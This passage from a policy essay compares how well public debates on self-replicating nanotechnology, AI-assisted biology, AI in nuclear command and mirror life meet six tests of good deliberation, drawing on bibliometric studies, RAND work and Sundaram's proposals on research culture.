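5. Openness to refutation: the people raising the alarm have said what evidence would change their minds, and some participants have changed theirs.
6. A traceable effect on decisions: a law, budget, grant condition or product rule reflects the conclusions, or an official has answered them in writing.

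Some of these tests conflict. Debating a technology early does well on timing but leaves people with little evidence to refute anyone. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, connects this with the "Collingridge dilemma", in which a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects. Waiting for every affected country to take part can also leave no time for precautions. Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* endorses a call for institutions that can both act before they are certain and give "political voice to those who will live with the results".

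A debate could pass all six tests and still reach the wrong conclusion about mirror bacteria, because the tests show only whether somebody would have been likely to catch a mistake.

### What the counts measure

Researchers have tried to measure attention to catastrophic risks by counting documents. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) found 97 mentions of existential risks in the UN's digital library. Nuclear war accounted for 67, leaving 30 for all other dangers, including AI and engineered organisms. Boyd and Wilson wanted UN members to take up AI and synthetic biology as they already do nuclear war and asteroids.

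That count is now old. Since 2020 the General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, and the Secretary-General's advisers have published a brief on mirror life. The UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council have also published *Hazards with escalation potential*, a briefing by Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023). Counting mentions is also a crude method, because it gives a passing remark the same weight as a treaty proposal and can miss a document on dangerous pathogens that never describes them as a threat to human survival.

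Many governments also prepare a national risk assessment, which compares dangers by likelihood and harm. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments*, a review of practice in twenty member countries, describes societies as increasingly complex and interconnected, so officials have reason to consider how one hazard affects another. But Wilson and a co-author explain in a summary of their 2023 research that the process often excludes low-probability risks. Suppose an assessment looks one year ahead and drops anything less likely than 1%. It would leave out an engineered epidemic with an annual risk of 0.3%, although the chance of at least one such epidemic in 25 years would be about 7%.

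A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks. RAND (2024) carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and organised it around six threats and hazards, one of which is AI. Separate headings make it easier to assign each danger to a department, but they don't show whether the analysts considered how AI changes the other five, so anyone judging the assessment's coverage has to read the chapters.

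Academic research on these risks has grown quickly from a small base. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched an open database for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437. They removed many irrelevant ones, and the number of remaining documents per year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, roughly 23% a year.

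They then grouped documents that cited the same sources and found ten clusters. These include one on AI, one on pandemics and one on emerging biotechnologies, but none is named after nuclear war or a combination of technologies. The method puts each document in a single cluster, so a paper on viruses designed with AI would count towards only one of these subjects. Research on combinations could therefore exist without having its own cluster.

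The total depends heavily on where researchers look. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) found only 455 documents on existential risk and 131 on global catastrophic risk in Scopus, a commercial database. Jehn and colleagues searched full texts where they could, which probably explains much of the difference.

Sundaram and Mani also looked at where the authors worked. The United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the publications, South and Southeast Asia for 3.6%, and Africa, where nearly a fifth of the world's people live, for 1.1%. They searched only English-language literature, so the true imbalance may be smaller.

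All these searches miss important work. Sundaram and Mani point out that people in the field often share ideas in informal online documents and forum posts. A search for two phrases also misses research that uses neither. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is more informative about AI and biology than many papers on existential risk, but a search would find it only if its text contained one of the phrases. Companies' unpublished tests and governments' secret studies don't appear in any public database.

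Money is even harder to count, because donors, governments and companies categorise their spending differently. *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) describes a small but fast-growing field with large amounts of private funding. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants and Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab show that large sums are available, but neither total shows how much goes to research on how AI and biology interact.

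### Too divided, too slow or too alarmed

Many specialists think the debate is too small and too divided by technology. In *Why Have We Built Such a Fragile World?* (2026), Boyd and Wilson list six fields that study global risk, from disaster research to behavioural science, and argue that each understands only part of it. The European Leadership Network's policy handbook *How to save the world* (2025) describes nuclear, climate, biological and technological risks as interconnected and calls for a joint international approach. Sundaram and Mani find that governments usually manage such risks one hazard at a time. The rules on nuclear war and biological weapons are comparatively advanced, but Sundaram and Mani think it unclear whether even these were written with a global catastrophe in mind.

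The evidence that the debate is divided is stronger than the evidence that it is too small. Publishing 150 papers a year might be plenty if they addressed the right questions. The division has had specific consequences. For example, participants in the 2019 meeting on mirror bacteria had no immunologist to consult.

Officials can create similar gaps by sorting research into categories. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, explains that oversight often depends on which organism or DNA sequence a project uses. Synthetic cells range from chemical mixtures that can't copy themselves to systems with a genome, so they fit such categories badly. Tucholski would rather judge a system by its properties, purpose and where people will use it. That approach would also suit combined risks, since a reviewer would assess what a virus could do, whether or not AI had helped to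 design it.

Adam Day of the UN University thinks researchers already give enough warning. At GESDA's event in Geneva, he said that people had known about the catastrophic effects of climate change for thirty years, and that the problem was "policy lag" rather than a lack of anticipation.

His diagnosis fits AI in nuclear command well, because specialists have discussed the danger at workshops since at least 2018 and governments have responded with promises that nobody can verify. It fits AI combined with biology less well, because there is far less evidence than climate scientists have from decades of measurements. Only nine people finished the core tasks in the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices, so an official who hesitates to restrict AI models may be waiting for evidence rather than ignoring it.

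One government acted fairly quickly on mirror life. In June 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters, in *Will government agencies in the U.S., EU, or UK classify mirror biology* (2025), whether agencies would do so by the end of 2030 under rules for dual-use research, which has both helpful and harmful uses. In July 2026, only 19 months after the scientists' public warning, the US government included the creation of mirror organisms in its policy on dangerous research, though this may or may not meet the exact terms of the question.

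The following month, RAND nevertheless found that people recognise mirror biology as a governance challenge but have made no concerted effort to govern it. Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026) quotes the RAND publication of 18 August, which describes this as the "most pressing deficit". The finding is consistent with the American policy, because one country's conditions on its own grants are not a concerted effort.

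The finding supports Day, but another RAND project suggests that slowness is only part of the explanation. RAND says there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. For example, a minister who wanted to legislate would not know what to put in the law until scientists settle whether research should stop before the creation of a mirror ribosome.

Others think hypothetical dangers already get too much attention. Nordmann's objection to imagined futures and Andrew Ellington's low ranking of mirror life are two examples. *Global existential risks* (2023), from the Canadian government's foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, reports growing scepticism about the whole subject. It also raises the question of how governments should divide limited money and attention among threats that differ in likelihood and timing. GESDA says public concern about mirror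 biology has focused on an organism that may never exist, although mirror molecules have promising uses today.

Attention is limited. Jehn and colleagues found that in 2020, as COVID-19 spread, publications on pandemics increased while those in every other cluster fell or stayed level. They suggest that researchers had switched subjects. This supports the sceptics' view that attention to one danger can reduce attention to another, but it also suggests that researchers turn to a real emergency when one occurs.

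To show that the attention is excessive, critics would need to identify something more useful that people neglected because of it. A few hundred papers a year are unlikely to have displaced much. Ministers' time is scarcer, so a record of the hours they spend on mirror life and on ordinary outbreaks would be better evidence than any count of publications.

### Starting in the laboratory

Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks governance should begin in research culture. In her 2023 chapter she rejects the choice between leaving scientists alone and controlling them from above. She uses "governance" to mean everything that shapes a technology, including how researchers train, what their colleagues expect of them and who pays for their work.

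One of Sundaram's examples is community biology laboratories, where people do experiments outside universities and companies. Some specialists in existential risk worry that a lone amateur could engineer a pathogen in one. She found that many of these laboratories require members to follow a code of ethics. Some interview applicants or insist that people work in pairs or groups, so that others can see what they are doing. She also cites a major AI conference that began requiring authors in 2020 to describe the wider consequences of their research.

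Sundaram makes several proposals:

- Universities would teach science students about existential risk in courses designed for their own discipline.
- Professional societies would add global responsibility to codes of ethics that now deal mainly with matters such as plagiarism and consent.
- The office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention would ask institutions to send a wider range of working scientists to its expert meetings, not only those whose research people already consider risky.
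- Universities would disclose money from industries that contribute to existential risk. She reports that Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment gives more than £8.5 million to over 50 universities.

She acknowledges that good teaching may not be enough, because a doctoral student who sees a danger still depends on a supervisor for equipment, money and a future reference. She therefore wants universities to support students who raise concerns.

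Culture matters even when there are formal rules. Under the American policy on dangerous research, researchers have to declare whether the policy covers their project, and someone who has never heard of the danger could honestly give the wrong answer. Scientists can also notice a risky result months before a regulator reads about it.

But a code of ethics won't stop someone who intends to cause harm and works alone, and it puts little pressure on a company that fears losing to a rival. Sundaram's evidence about community laboratories comes partly from interviews with their members, who, she notes, have a strong incentive to appear responsible. Improving research culture is therefore a good first step against accidents and unnoticed dangers, but deliberate attacks and commercial races require enforceable rules.

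### Four debates compared

The table rates four debates as good, partial, weak or unknown on each test. The ratings are judgements based on public evidence up to late 2026, except for nanotechnology, where they apply to the debate between 1999 and 2006. "Evidence missing" marks where further evidence could change the rating.

| Test | Self-replicating nanotechnology | AI with biology | AI in nuclear command | Mirror life |
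|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of interactions | Partial. Joy and the ETC Group looked across technologies, but the Foresight group and the British academies studied nanotechnology alone. | Good. Researchers have compared people working with and without AI and collected conditional forecasts. | Partial. Specialists have listed ways AI could cause escalation. Evidence missing: a public estimate of the risk with and without AI. | Weak. The main scientific documents say little about whether AI could speed up the work. |
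| The right disciplines | Good. Chemists and engineers argued publicly about whether the machines could work. | Good. Recent meetings have included both AI and biosecurity specialists. | Unknown. Evidence missing: officers who know the systems can't discuss them openly. | Good since 2024. The working group included immunologists and ecologists, although it listed no expertise in glycans. |
| Representation of those at risk | Partial. Britain had a citizens' jury, but only twelve people attended the workshop that drafted the Foresight rules. | Weak. The experts in Paris came from advanced economies, and organisers have rarely consulted lay people. | Weak. Other countries can pass resolutions, but nuclear-armed states can ignore them. | Weak. Experts from more than 20 countries backed the 2025 statement, but few lay people have taken part. |
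| Timing | Good. Nobody could build the machines then, and nobody can now. | Partial. Models did well on written tests before most rules existed, but nobody has shown that they greatly help beginners in a laboratory. | Unknown. Evidence missing: outsiders can't see how much AI these systems already use. | Good. Scientists put a mirror bacterium at least a decade away. |
| Openness to refutation | Good. Critics named specific obstacles, and Drexler changed his emphasis. | Good. After one trial, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimates. | Weak. Nobody can run realistic trials, and secrecy limits outside checks. | Partial. Critics can test particular claims, but the 2024 authors did not specify what evidence would change their minds. |
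| A traceable effect on decisions | Unknown. Evidence missing: nobody was building the machines, so the Foresight rules had nothing to restrain. | Partial. European and Californian measures address biological misuse. Evidence missing: which deliberations influenced them. | Partial. Some governments have promised human control, but outsiders can't verify it. | Good. An American funding ban covers mirror organisms, though not privately funded work. |

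Adding up the ratings would be a mistake. Nanotechnology rates well on timing only because nobody has built the feared machine, and a weak rating matters more when the danger is close.

The mirror-life debate also had unusually favourable circumstances. An opinion article, Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, attributes the halt in research to five conditions:

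- Scientists in the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability.
- The community was small enough to coordinate.
- No state had tied its competitive position to getting there first.
- The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

The article overstates the agreement, since Ellington and others dispute the danger. A single case also can't show that all five conditions were necessary. But AI combined with biology clearly lacks at least three of them, because companies have invested heavily in AI, very many people use the models, and the United States and China are competing. An organiser who copied the mirror-life meetings exactly should still expect a smaller effect on AI.

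Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy about mirror life impractical and destabilising, because the materials and skills are available in many countries. Governments with nuclear weapons, however, have reason to keep secrets, since an enemy could use details of a warning system to deceive it. More public meetings would therefore do little to fill the gaps in the debate on nuclear command. Governments could still publish the number of false alarms each year and say whether software contributed, which would give outsiders some evidence about the danger without revealing how the system works.

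None of the four debates rates well on representation, which supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field does not reflect most people's values. The think tank ORF Middle East writes that discussions of mirror biology have expanded globally, but the main conferences took place in Britain, France, the United States and Singapore. Holding the next one in Nairobi or São Paulo would help a little, but letting people from those regions choose some of the questions would help more.

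The good rating for mirror life on timing may not last. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published in November, Glickstein (2026) suggests that scientists might create mirror life in the next ten to 30 years. In December 2024, the 38 scientists said it was at least a decade away. Perhaps almost two years of research, including the work on SpudCell, brought it no closer, or perhaps nobody has updated the estimate. Forecasters who publish such an estimate should say when they last reviewed it and which laboratory result would make them shorten it.
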